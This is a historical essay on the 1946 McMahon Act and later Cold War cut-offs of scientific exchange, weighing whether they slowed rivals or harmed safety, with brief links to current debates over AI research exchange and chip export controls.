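# What cutting off scientific collaboration did to safety: the McMahon Act, Cold War restrictions and AI research exchange

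## What was shared, what was cut off, and when

The McMahon Act, formally the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and commonly named after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, ended the United States' sharing of atomic research with Britain and Canada, its partners in building the first atomic bombs. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took control of the American programme on 1 January 1947 from the Manhattan Project, the Army organisation that had built the bombs. The same month, a small group of British ministers met in secret and launched an independent weapons programme, to be run without American designs, data or staff.

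A cut-off is a government's decision to end or sharply restrict an existing exchange of research, people or documents with another country. The McMahon Act is the best-documented example, and several others followed during and after the Cold War. Policymakers considering limits on exchanging AI research with rival countries face a similar choice, and the consequences of the older cases have had decades to emerge.

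### The wartime agreements

Britain began the war ahead in atomic research, and its leaders showed little interest when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941. By 1942 the Americans had overtaken them, and American officials were now reluctant to collaborate. In a February 1943 message reprinted by the International Churchill Society (2013), Churchill complained that the War Department wanted news of British experiments while refusing any information about its own. American officials had therefore already stopped sharing three years before the McMahon Act.

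Roosevelt and Churchill settled that dispute at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against others or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. Because the United States was paying for most of the plants, Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war industrial advantages beyond what the President thought fair.

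Under the agreement, access to information varied by subject. Members of a new Combined Policy Committee, drawn from the United States, Britain and Canada, would have complete access, as would their immediate technical advisers. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange ideas fully. Exchange on the design, construction and operation of large plants depended on ad hoc arrangements, which the committee would approve if they would help finish the bomb sooner. Britain would need large plants after the war, so the agreement gave it the weakest guarantee on the subject where it later had most to lose.

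In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met again at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a memorandum agreeing that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". According to the historian Andrew Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt never disclosed the memorandum to any member of his government.

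In practice, the exchange was less open than either text provided for. Nineteen scientists from the British project worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and disliked the collaboration, gave them limited roles, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) concludes that none of them had a complete picture of the project.

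### How the exchange ended

The exchange was failing before Congress voted. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy, but they soon disagreed about what it meant. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help, but American officials doubted the wisdom of helping to put such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. By April 1946 the British were complaining that they were not getting the information their programme needed. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was entitled to help in restarting it. Truman answered that he had meant only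 basic science, not plant designs. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reported that Attlee was also urging Canada's prime minister to take a strong position.

Congress was arguing over who should run atomic energy at home. Many Manhattan Project scientists opposed the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped draft, because it left room for military control and set heavy penalties for sharing findings. McMahon's competing bill put civilians in charge and, in Brown's account, at first offered the prospect of some international exchange. Then in February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada whose sources included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory. Congress changed the title of the bill's tenth section from "Dissemination of Information"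 to "Control of Information". The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June, the House followed on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

Section 10 of the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) barred the Commission from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against destructive use existed. For weapons information, the Act relied on criminal penalties. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and using that material to generate power. A person who passed on such data with reason to believe that it would give an advantage to "any foreign nation" faced up to ten years in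 prison, or up to twenty if they intended to give that advantage. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the person intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence, so Brown's statement that communicating Restricted Data was punishable by death is too broad.

These clauses made no distinction between allies and enemies. Section 5 also made it a crime to export fissionable material or to take part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad, so an American engineer could not lawfully help run a British plutonium plant. The Commission could remove data from the restricted category if it judged that publication would do no harm, but it had no clear way to share data with Britain alone.

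The wartime agreements could not override the McMahon Act. Section 8 gave precedence only to treaties approved by the Senate and to international agreements that Congress approved after the Act became law. Roosevelt had made the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements on his own authority, so neither qualified.

Most members of Congress probably did not know about the agreements. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) record that in February 1947, six months after the vote, Acheson told the committee what Washington would do "if it became necessary" to inform the relevant committees of Congress. Brown places the disclosure in 1947, when the new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy began to oversee the programme. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, a draft of testimony to the Joint Committee, Lovett (1948) referred to "certain secret war-time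 agreements" and said that its members now knew the American position, "as was not formerly the case". Neither official said that every member had been ignorant in 1946, and a few may have heard something. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. But he was a politician talking to an aggrieved ally six years later, and the spy scandal would have pushed Congress towards secrecy in any case.

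The ban on exchange with Britain loosened in stages. In January 1948, an informal arrangement called the modus vivendi reopened exchange in a short list of technical areas. In 1951, Congress passed *Public Law 235*, which allowed some Restricted Data to be shared with other nations under conditions. Congress did not amend the law enough for the two countries to resume joint work on weapons until 1958. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, the United States still exchanges no Restricted Data with other nations except through listed exceptions.

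### The later cut-offs

Governments made the other decisions for different reasons and against different countries.

| Date | Who cut off whom | Allies or rivals | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States cut off Britain and Canada | Allies | Atomic information, civil and military |
| 1950s | The United States refused visas to some foreign scientists and passports to some of its own | Both | Travel to laboratories and conferences |
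| 1959–60 | The Soviet Union cut off China | Allies becoming rivals | Help with the bomb, then the work of Soviet advisers in China |
| From the 1970s | The United States restricted cryptography, the science of codes | Nearly all foreign countries | Exports of strong encryption and, at times, open research |
| 1980s | The United States restricted scientists from the Soviet bloc | Rivals | Access to some conferences, campuses and papers |
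| 1999 | The United States cut off China | Rivals | Cooperation between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories |

Cryptography fits the definition loosely, since American officials were trying to control a subject rather than exclude a particular partner. It belongs here because the restrictions interrupted an open exchange of research and bore directly on the security of products people used.

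Whether the excluded country was an ally affects how far the lessons of one cut-off apply to another. Britain had helped to build the bomb, and in 1946 it had scientists at home who remembered the work. They had tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. A rival that had never taken part would have had much less to draw on, so a cut-off that failed to stop Britain might still have slowed another country.

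### Reactors, bombs and locks

Several of the later disputes depend on how a bomb programme works. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, with less than 1 per cent of the lighter uranium-235. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus gives off energy and two or three further neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. A graphite reactor is a large stack of graphite blocks with channels for uranium fuel. Neutrons slow down as they bounce off the carbon atoms, which lets a chain reaction continue in natural uranium. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb some of the neutrons and turn into plutonium-239 over several days. Workers remove the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive, and extract the plutonium chemically. The reactor also produces a great deal of heat, which its operators must keep removing.

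In an implosion bomb, a shell of ordinary explosive surrounds a plutonium core that is not dense enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. The explosive detonates on all sides at once, squeezing the core evenly until it is dense enough.

The need for an even squeeze makes a safe design possible. A fire, a fall or an aircraft crash might set off the explosive at a single point. One-point safety requires that a warhead give no significant nuclear yield when that happens. The American standard allows at most one chance in a million that the yield will exceed the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. A warhead that meets the standard can still blow apart and scatter plutonium over the land around it.

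A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps anyone from using a nuclear weapon without an enabling code, so that a thief, or a soldier acting without orders, cannot set it off. In nuclear work, PALs count as security, which means preventing theft or unauthorised use, rather than safety, which means preventing accidents. A bomb can therefore be one-point safe without having a PAL.

Both kinds of knowledge are closely related to knowledge of how to build weapons. Engineers cannot judge whether a warhead is one-point safe without studying how its explosive and core behave. Congress had defined Restricted Data to include everything about making and using weapons, so it also covered the information needed to prevent accidents.

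### Three questions and a difficulty

Each cut-off raises three questions. The first is about speed: whether the excluded country built its weapons sooner, later or at about the same time as it would have with the exchange still open. The second is about safety: whether engineers on either side designed, tested or operated something more dangerously because they lacked what the others knew. The third is how the cut-off affected verification, which means checking by technical means what another country has tested, built or promised not to build. Scientists do much of this checking, and may need to know each other's methods to do it.

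It is hard to say what was shared, what was cut off, and when, because other restrictions usually accompany a cut-off. Secrecy within a country can keep a fact from an engineer as effectively as a ban on sharing it with foreigners. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, traces the wartime practice of telling each person only what their task required. Civilian science administrators adopted it before the Army took over the atomic bomb project, and the secretary of their committee later thought they had probably carried it too far. A British scientist who lacked some detail in 1947 may already have lacked it at Los Alamos in 1945.

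Britain's poverty and haste also make it hard to tell what the cutoff caused. Britain began its programme during an economic collapse, after the United States abruptly ended Lend-Lease, its wartime aid. If a British reactor later had an accident, the cause could be missing American data, a small budget or a tight deadline. According to Brown, British officials began contingency plans for plutonium production in September 1945, almost a year before the McMahon Act. The Act therefore cannot have given them the idea, though it may have changed how quickly or how well they carried it out.

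Each case therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but no one can observe how Britain would have fared had it kept receiving American data. Historians can compare one programme before and after an exchange stopped or resumed, or compare it with the programme of a similar country that was not cut off. The most useful evidence is a record showing which fact was missing, who needed it and what they did without it.

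In 1940, before the United States entered the war, American physicists chose to withhold a paper showing that carbon absorbs neutrons only weakly, which made graphite an excellent material for a reactor. German physicists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons. They never obtained enough of it for key experiments. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* says only that the German programme might have been significantly different with the American figures. Scientists, rather than a government, withheld the result, but the link between the missing fact and the wrong decision can be traced. A Soviet physicist also noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

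## The case for cutting off exchange

Before anyone had tested a bomb, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States stayed ahead in atomic weapons "its future will be much safer". That November, he explained his reasoning at length to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), which McMahon chaired.

Groves, the members of Congress who wanted secrecy and the officials who later resisted renewed exchange with Britain made different but compatible arguments. A country cannot take back knowledge it has shared, and keeping that knowledge secret then depends on the partner's security too. Sharing only safety information does not avoid the problem, because much of it also helps engineers design weapons or produce the material for them. A country that keeps its lead has time to be careful, and it can relax its limits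 later if they prove too strict.

### What Groves told the senators

Groves distinguished between knowing the science and being able to build the plants. He said other nations could catch up on the science in about two years if they spent heavily. A country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to produce a bomb. With a great deal of help from the United States, England and Switzerland, which made precision machinery, it might need five to seven. By those estimates, withholding help would delay a bomb by 8 to 15 years.

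The help Groves had in mind was exact designs, specifications and metallurgical processes, "everything that a man has to know in order to do the job". At Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, the contractor DuPont had more than 10,000 subcontractors. Groves thought at least half of them had supplied something that required special know-how, some of which had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn. Much of what he wanted to protect was therefore tacit knowledge. The Smyth Report, the government's published account of the project, explained the basic physics but not how to keep a separation plant running. If Groves was right, visits and joint work gave away more than papers did.

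He also warned against sharing research with a country that kept its own secret. If both sides kept secrets, he expected the United States to stay ahead for good. If the Americans published everything and a rival published nothing, he expected the rival to pull ahead eventually, because it would also make discoveries that the Americans did not know about. That argument was weak in Britain's case, because Britain wanted full exchange in both directions. When Lovett defended the modus vivendi to the Joint Committee in January 1948, he said, "We stand to learn more than we give."

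McMahon pressed Groves on his figures until he agreed they were a guess and added that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than four years later. Spies had helped it, so it was not the isolated country Groves had described, but it also took less time than the five to seven years he had allowed for a country with open help from Western industry.

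Groves supported free travel between countries by scientists, engineers and other citizens, which he told the senators would do more to prevent war than inspection could. Inspectors would need to enter every factory and many private houses, he said, and he could not imagine a capable inspector forgetting his national loyalty. He wanted to keep production secret because he did not trust verification to replace secrecy. He also thought it impossible to release only the peaceful half of the subject. He said "you cannot separate the peace and the war", since the same plants made the material for both.

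Congress then wrote that view into the definition of Restricted Data. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the 1946 law was the first American statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information, and it carried the wartime controls into peacetime. Two of the senators who had questioned Groves, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, later became the most stubborn opponents of exchange with Britain. In July 1949 Truman and Acheson asked congressional leaders to support a full partnership. Vandenberg objected that this meant bailing out the British again, and asked whether the United States could make all the weapons and set some aside for Britain. Hickenlooper thought the plan would violate the Act.

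### Safety information and weapons information

The officials who ran the exchange had to decide where safety information ended and weapons information began. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission's early years, describes how the five commissioners argued over the modus vivendi. Lewis Strauss, who had reluctantly accepted the arrangement, worried about its provision for exchange on health and safety. He said this information was essential to defence against radiological warfare, in which an attacker spreads radioactive material to harm people. Sumner Pike accepted the point but thought that medical research and protecting workers mattered more. The Commission approved the nine proposed areas on the understanding that every topic within them would need separate approval.

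Strauss feared that an enemy would use a table of safe radiation doses to protect its own people. His example is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can build a bomb from that table.

Strauss had a better case on reactor materials. In June 1948 the commissioners discussed sharing the fundamental properties of the materials used in reactors, which any engineer running one would want to know. Three American scientists had just returned from Britain, where John Cockcroft, the head of the Harwell research establishment, had told them that Britain's planned reactors were meant to make plutonium. Strauss argued that the Commission would be helping Britain make weapons material and would get nothing of equal value in return. His colleagues answered that every reactor makes plutonium, that Britain had learned enough during the war to build a bomb alone, and that it had never hidden its intention.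 They approved the topic in July, with Strauss dissenting.

James Fisk, the Commission's director of research, then authorised Cyril Smith to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" at Harwell. Smith was a metallurgist who had helped to prepare plutonium for the wartime bombs, and he was going to England with his family anyway. Neither man thought the phrase covered weapons. But solid plutonium goes through more changes of crystal structure with temperature than any other metal, and engineers have to understand those changes to make either reactor fuel or a bomb core.

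Strauss saw the authorisation on 12 August and insisted that Pike, the acting chairman, stop Smith before he talked. Pike sent repeated messages to the home of Smith's sister near Birmingham while Smith toured Scotland and the Lake District by car. Pike reached Smith by telephone the next day, before Smith had been to Harwell.

The affair supports two of the claims behind the cut-off. Two experienced scientists acting in good faith had put a weapons subject on the permitted list, and the Commission could correct the mistake only because Smith had gone on holiday first. The affair also damaged the exchange. Hewlett and Duncan describe all of it, including the parts that had nothing to do with bombs, as almost in shambles afterwards.

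### Nunn May, Fuchs and a partner's security

Strauss told Defense Secretary James Forrestal in July 1948 that he objected to Britain making atomic bombs, but not to its having them, because information might leak from Britain or an invading army might capture the plants. That September, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, said they could not justify wider exchange on military grounds. If the two countries returned to their wartime partnership, the Joint Chiefs wanted Britain to keep no atomic plants or stockpiles at home. When an American official said that some of his colleagues feared British leaks to Moscow, the head of the British scientific mission in Washington answered that Britain had repeatedly invited the Americans to review its security, an invitation they had not yet accepted.

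The known spy cases were good evidence for the American critics. Nunn May had gone to Montreal as a member of the British staff. In 1945 he gave Soviet military intelligence officers in Canada written information on atomic research and tiny samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, both of which can sustain a chain reaction. He had not worked on the design of the bomb and did not pass on a design. Brown points out that Truman and the two prime ministers already knew about the spy network when they promised cooperation in November 1945. The discovery alone did not turn them against exchange. The public scandal came three months later.

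Klaus Fuchs did far more harm. He was a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. British security officers had cleared him, and the Americans accepted their word. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, he gave the Soviet Union the plans for the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that he attended a high-level meeting at Los Alamos in 1946 on the design of the "Super", the proposed hydrogen bomb. The meeting took place in April, while Congress was debating the McMahon bill.

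Fuchs returned to the United States in November 1947, more than a year after the Act came into force. An FBI file on the case shows that a British official asked the Commission to clear him for the visit and that its general manager did so by letter about two weeks later. The FBI had no record of the Commission asking it to check his name. The Commission was still accepting British judgement of British scientists, as the wartime project had done.

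The cases of Nunn May and Fuchs support the claim that sharing secrets with a partner exposes a country to that partner's weak security. They give less support to the remedy Congress chose. By August 1946 Nunn May was in prison and Fuchs had already passed on the design of the bomb, which no American law could undo. The United States then withheld from the British government designs that the Soviet government already had. Brown thinks Fuchs's spying does much to explain how the Soviet Union was able to explode an implosion bomb in 1949. Excluding foreigners would not have stopped every leak either, since the United States executed two of its own citizens, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

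The case of Donald Maclean is a better argument for restriction after 1946. He handled atomic energy affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, and the Nuclear Museum lists him among the Soviet spies who had penetrated the British project. In March 1948 he called on the secretary of the Combined Policy Committee to tell the Americans that Britain was building atomic weapons. The Act had kept many technical secrets from British scientists, but a Soviet agent was still taking part in the diplomacy that governed the exchange.

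### How Fuchs's confession ended the talks

The British and American governments were negotiating a much closer partnership when British investigators caught Fuchs. In December 1949 the Americans proposed a complete exchange of information. Under the proposal, Britain would limit itself to two plutonium reactors, their chemical plants and research at Harwell, and would trade its plutonium for American weapons. Britain replied on 29 December, accepting most of this but reserving the right to keep developing its own weapons. By 18 January two State Department officials thought the British had come close to the American position on weapons research.

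Fuchs signed his confession on 27 January, and Strauss told the other commissioners about it on 2 February. At the same meeting, Strauss complained that giving Britain a method of purifying zirconium, a reactor metal, amounted to declassifying the method. The next morning McMahon read the newspaper reports aloud to the Joint Committee and said, "Apparently we are in a hell of a mess". Acheson, quoted by Brown, later wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

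Hewlett and Duncan agree that Fuchs ended any hope of an integrated programme, but think its chances were already doubtful. The commissioners disliked the British reply when they discussed it on 5 January, three weeks before Fuchs confessed. Strauss complained that it did not mention common war plans, and others worried about its three-year time limit and how American industry would react. Congress would probably also have had to approve any agreement.

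Officials had also considered whether exchange with Britain would help the Soviet programme. At Princeton in January 1949, a group from the Commission, the State Department and the military concluded that American aid to Britain would neither hasten nor delay a Soviet bomb. They were too confident, because they did not know that Fuchs and Maclean were Soviet spies. But the Soviet Union was only months from its first test, so the danger was that a new leak would help with later designs, not with that bomb.

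### What the United States did with its lead

Groves told the senators that they had at least five to seven years "in which the problems of the world can be settled", by which he meant diplomacy. He also described one way the lead had made work less hurried. During the war, any material held up in the plants had meant more days of fighting, but by November 1945, he said, operators no longer had to rush material through.

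That relief ended before the American monopoly did. In July 1949, six weeks before the Soviet test, David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, told congressional leaders that the plants would have to run at full capacity to meet the Joint Chiefs' weapon goals. The pressure came from American military planning. The pace rose again after the Soviet test, and on 31 January 1950 Truman directed the Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

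The official history gives mixed evidence on whether the lead made anything safer. It covers the Commission's work on reactor safeguards in 1948 and 1949, and a long dispute over weapons security, specifically whether civilians or the armed services should hold the finished bombs. It cannot settle whether the lead made warheads safer. Hewlett and Duncan explained in their 1972 preface that classification forced them to cut material, and that the most troubling cuts were in the passages on weapon development.

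Other records on warheads do not support the idea that designers used the monopoly to make them safe. In the early bombs, crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosive and inserted it only when preparing for use, so a fire in storage could not cause a nuclear explosion. This was a real protection, but it came from the way the bombs were built and handled. American laboratories began a dedicated series of one-point safety tests in 1955, six years after the monopoly ended and in the middle of an arms race. They ran the tests because they were turning to weapons with the core sealed inside, which made the old precaution impossible.

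Supporters of restrictions on China now argue for preserving a lead in AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that controls on advanced chips could keep the United States and its allies ahead, and that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he also made a safety argument, that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment would give democracies a few years they could spend building powerful AI more carefully. His argument in both essays is about hardware, so it bears more on the value of a lead than on whether American and Chinese researchers should talk to each other.

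### Lifting the limits later

Defenders of a cut-off can argue that a government that shares too much cannot undo it, while one that shares too little can share more later. American policy loosened in steps. *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (1953) set out a policy that President Eisenhower had just approved. Officials were to assume that the rate of leakage from allies to the Soviet Union would be "very high", but to tell those allies more anyway, because the allies needed to plan their own defence. The United States would share information on the effects of weapons, their use in battle and Soviet capabilities, but withhold weapon design, the size of the stockpile and most details of where the weapons were. According to the staff paper attached to the policy, controls on material and equipment were easier to devise and "more dependable than controls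 over information and ideas".

The limits were hard to lift. In September 1949 the British ambassador called the exchange under the modus vivendi slow, cumbersome and incomplete, and Cockcroft complained that some of the approved areas had never had any exchange. That summer Walter Zinn, who ran the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, had refused to discuss classified subjects with any British visitor until someone clarified the rules. The American negotiators could promise better administration but could not add new areas without Congress's permission.

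Full exchange resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellites and alarmed the American defence establishment. Brown credits Britain's new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, with using that alarm to persuade Eisenhower to pool British and American efforts. Britain had already tested its own plutonium bomb in October 1952, and Churchill had recommended building a hydrogen bomb.

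## The case that cut-offs backfire, and the restrictions on scientists' travel

Many scientists, and some of the officials who ran exchanges, believe that a cut-off harms the country imposing it more than the country it excludes. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos and later worked with Russian and Chinese weapons scientists, argues this in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. He rejects the common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by theft. He thinks this belief underestimates China's ability to innovate and ignores what cooperation achieved, though he is defending work he took part in.

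Critics of cut-offs expect an excluded country to build its own capacity. Britain, France and China all later tested their own atomic bombs. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a panel of scientists and former officials argued that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. Once one country has shown that something works, others can invest in it with confidence.

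Critics also say that the country imposing the limits ends up knowing less about the other side's work, because its scientists no longer visit the other side's laboratories or find out which problems interest the people there. They add that professional trust and common standards depend on personal contact. Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador to Moscow whose archive informs American Diplomacy's *How U.S.-Soviet Scientific and Technical Exchanges Helped End the Cold War* (2019), argued that meeting people in person affects the decisions officials make.

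These claims are in tension, because if people pass on skills and standards mainly by working together, ending joint work should also slow the excluded country, as Groves expected. The critics therefore need to show that the excluded country recovers from its loss sooner than the country that cut it off.

### Visas and passports after 1950

Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada sponsored the two laws behind the best-known Cold War limits on scientists' travel. The Internal Security Act of 1950 barred foreigners from entering because of their political beliefs, activities or memberships. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 rewrote immigration law and kept political grounds for exclusion. Congress passed both over Truman's vetoes.

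Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born British chemist and philosopher who later coined the term "tacit knowledge", was one of the people the law kept out. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Teachers Protest Bar Of Anti-Commie Prof* (1952), he applied in January 1951 for a visa to take up a chair at the University of Chicago. Nearly a year and a half later, the State Department told him he was inadmissible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had called him Britain's leading anti-communist scholar.

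Delays kept scientists out as effectively as refusals did. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned on science policy, found that about a dozen foreign chemists could not attend the American Chemical Society's meeting in New York in September 1951. Five of them, from Switzerland, France and Italy, were due to give papers. Several other delegates, including one from communist Czechoslovakia, travelled on diplomatic passports and so entered without any check under the Act. The State Department blamed some of the delays on technical matters unrelated to the Act.

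In October 1952 the Bulletin devoted a special issue to the problem, with 26 cases and protests from Albert Einstein and four other Nobel laureates. JTA's *Leading U.S. Scientists Assail McCarran Immigration Act* counted all 26 as visa denials, but the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1952) called them cases of "difficulties", which could include delays. The State Department said it would study the files and assigned the work to its own Visa Division. The 1952 Act took effect only that December, so the cases arose under the 1950 Act and earlier rules.

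Opponents of the law had gathered the cases as examples, and nobody knew how many applicants had got through without trouble. The survey therefore shows that the law kept out some prominent anti-communists, but not how often. Counting refusals would also miss people who never applied. Time's *McCarran Curtain* reported that even scientists who would probably have got visas disliked the risk of a runaround at the consulate, and that it had become almost impossible to hold an international conference in the United States. The International Congress of Genetics later passed a resolution against such entry rules, and Time's *Dry Stream* described the resolution as aimed at the United States rather than the Soviet Union.

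Some claims about the damage went too far. Uilman's *McCarran Act Hits Science, Van Vleck Tells Physicists* reports a speech in which the Harvard physicist John Van Vleck said the United States would not have developed the atomic bomb or radar if such visa rules had been in force in 1942. Refugees and foreign scientists contributed a great deal to both, but many of the most important had arrived before 1942. Fuchs, who came later, had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and was the kind of visitor McCarran wanted to stop.

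The government also stopped some Americans from leaving. In 1952 the State Department refused a passport to the chemist Linus Pauling, who had planned to attend a meeting in London on the structure of proteins. The refusal was an injustice, but there is only weak evidence that it kept him from discovering the structure of DNA. People sometimes say it did, because he might have seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London. But his colleague Robert Corey saw some of them in England, and Pauling got a passport in time to visit England that summer. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not authorised the State Department to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs.

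The strongest example of a backfire is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties, then prevented him from leaving the country for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. His case is unusual because the United States drove away a skilled scientist who was already working there, rather than keeping out one who wanted to come.

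### How contact resumed

Contact with Soviet scientists resumed after Stalin died in 1953. Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology that December, and in August 1955 the United Nations held a large conference on it in Geneva. Physicists there compared several countries' secret measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium nuclei split, and found that they agreed closely. Keeping them secret had mostly made each country repeat the others' work. China's communist government did not take part because it did not hold China's seat at the United Nations.

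The Pugwash conferences gave scientists an unofficial way to talk about nuclear weapons. The first, held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, brought together 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

An official agreement between the two governments followed in January 1958. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) records that Soviet negotiators asked for the clause on exchanges between the two national academies of sciences, which signed their own agreement in 1959. The Soviet government mainly wanted technology, while the American government wanted cultural and information programmes and often withheld approval of technical exchanges as leverage.

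The early exchanges were small and often frustrating. Doel (2025) recounts in *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* that the programme began with about 20 visits a year. When American officials proposed research on cold climates, which would have taken Americans close to Soviet missile and radar sites, an American geologist complained that "the Soviets froze up like permafrost". The programme eventually grew to hundreds of visits a year. Frank Press, a geophysicist who became President Carter's science adviser, said he had learned methods of computer learning and prediction from a Soviet mathematician and used them in his later work.

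In 1977 a review panel drew on surveys of more than 100 American participants and concluded that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them. The panel still thought the programme worthwhile, and valued it more for keeping up with Soviet science than for the research results. This is good evidence that contact lets a country see what the other side is doing, though much of it came from people who had enjoyed the visits.

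### The suspension of 1980

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became the country's best-known dissident. After the Soviet government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky, the governing council of the US National Academy of Sciences voted in February 1980 to suspend joint seminars, workshops and new projects with Soviet organisations for six months. It extended the suspension until 1985. The council meant it as a protest rather than a way to protect secrets, and it only loosely fits the definition of a cut-off because the Academy is a private body.

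The council let individual scientists decide for themselves whether to travel, and the exchange of individual visitors continued. It also exempted talks on arms control, which it considered too important to stop. Specialists from the two academies agreed in June 1981 on a plan for closed meetings and held the first in January 1982, during the suspension.

The US government made deeper cuts after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, reducing the programmes under 11 scientific agreements between the two countries. The National Academy of Sciences reported that visits under these agreements had fallen by 75 per cent by 1980. The academies' own exchange also shrank, from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, but the National Research Council attributes this to budget cuts at the agency that funded it.

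American scientists disagreed about whether to go to the Soviet Union. Soviet police jailed the microbiologist David Apirion for a night in 1980 after he visited people who had been refused permission to emigrate. He decided that the exchanges were unethical and never took part again. That summer, a group of climate researchers had to decide whether to attend a symposium in Siberia. Some called staying away a matter of principle, while others wanted to keep up personal contacts. Four of the group went.

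By 1985 the council had concluded that its links with the Soviet academy had become too weak to influence human rights cases, and it restored the full programme while Sakharov was still in exile. The suspension had therefore made the Academy less able to help the people it was protesting for. Once contact resumed, however, the Soviet academy's replies about individual scientists were usually discouraging, so the council may not have given up much influence. Many American participants remember the 1980s as a golden age of joint work. Doel attributes this partly to trust built over the previous two decades, which the partial suspension evidently did not destroy.

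### What the Corson panel found

By 1982 the dispute had spread from visitors to research papers. That August, the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from an optical engineering conference in San Diego a few days before it opened, as Dale Corson describes in *What price security?*. Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, was then leading the National Academy of Sciences panel on scientific communication, which the Academy had set up after talks with the Defense Department.

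The Corson panel asked how much the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from open American science, and what harm controls would do. Its 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency and William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief who later became defense secretary. All received secret briefings, and six with the highest clearances heard more sensitive intelligence.

They concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But they saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The six members with the highest clearances described universities as a "very small part" of the problem. They cited a senior intelligence official's estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services had been involved in about 70 per cent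 of the militarily useful acquisitions. Legal purchases and open publications accounted for most of the rest.

The six members largely acknowledged the finding's limits. Intelligence agencies had concentrated on the larger leaks and had not looked especially hard at open communication, and tracing a weapon to a campus conversation would have been very difficult. Some Soviet visitors had certainly gone beyond their agreed subjects, and a few had plainly broken the law.

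The government was also already screening visits. An interagency committee formally reviewed about 7 per cent of the proposed programmes it screened and judged that about a third of those, or roughly one in forty of all the programmes screened, posed significant problems. The government usually asked for changes to a visit rather than cancelling it. The low rate of leakage occurred with these checks in place, so it cannot show what would have happened without them.

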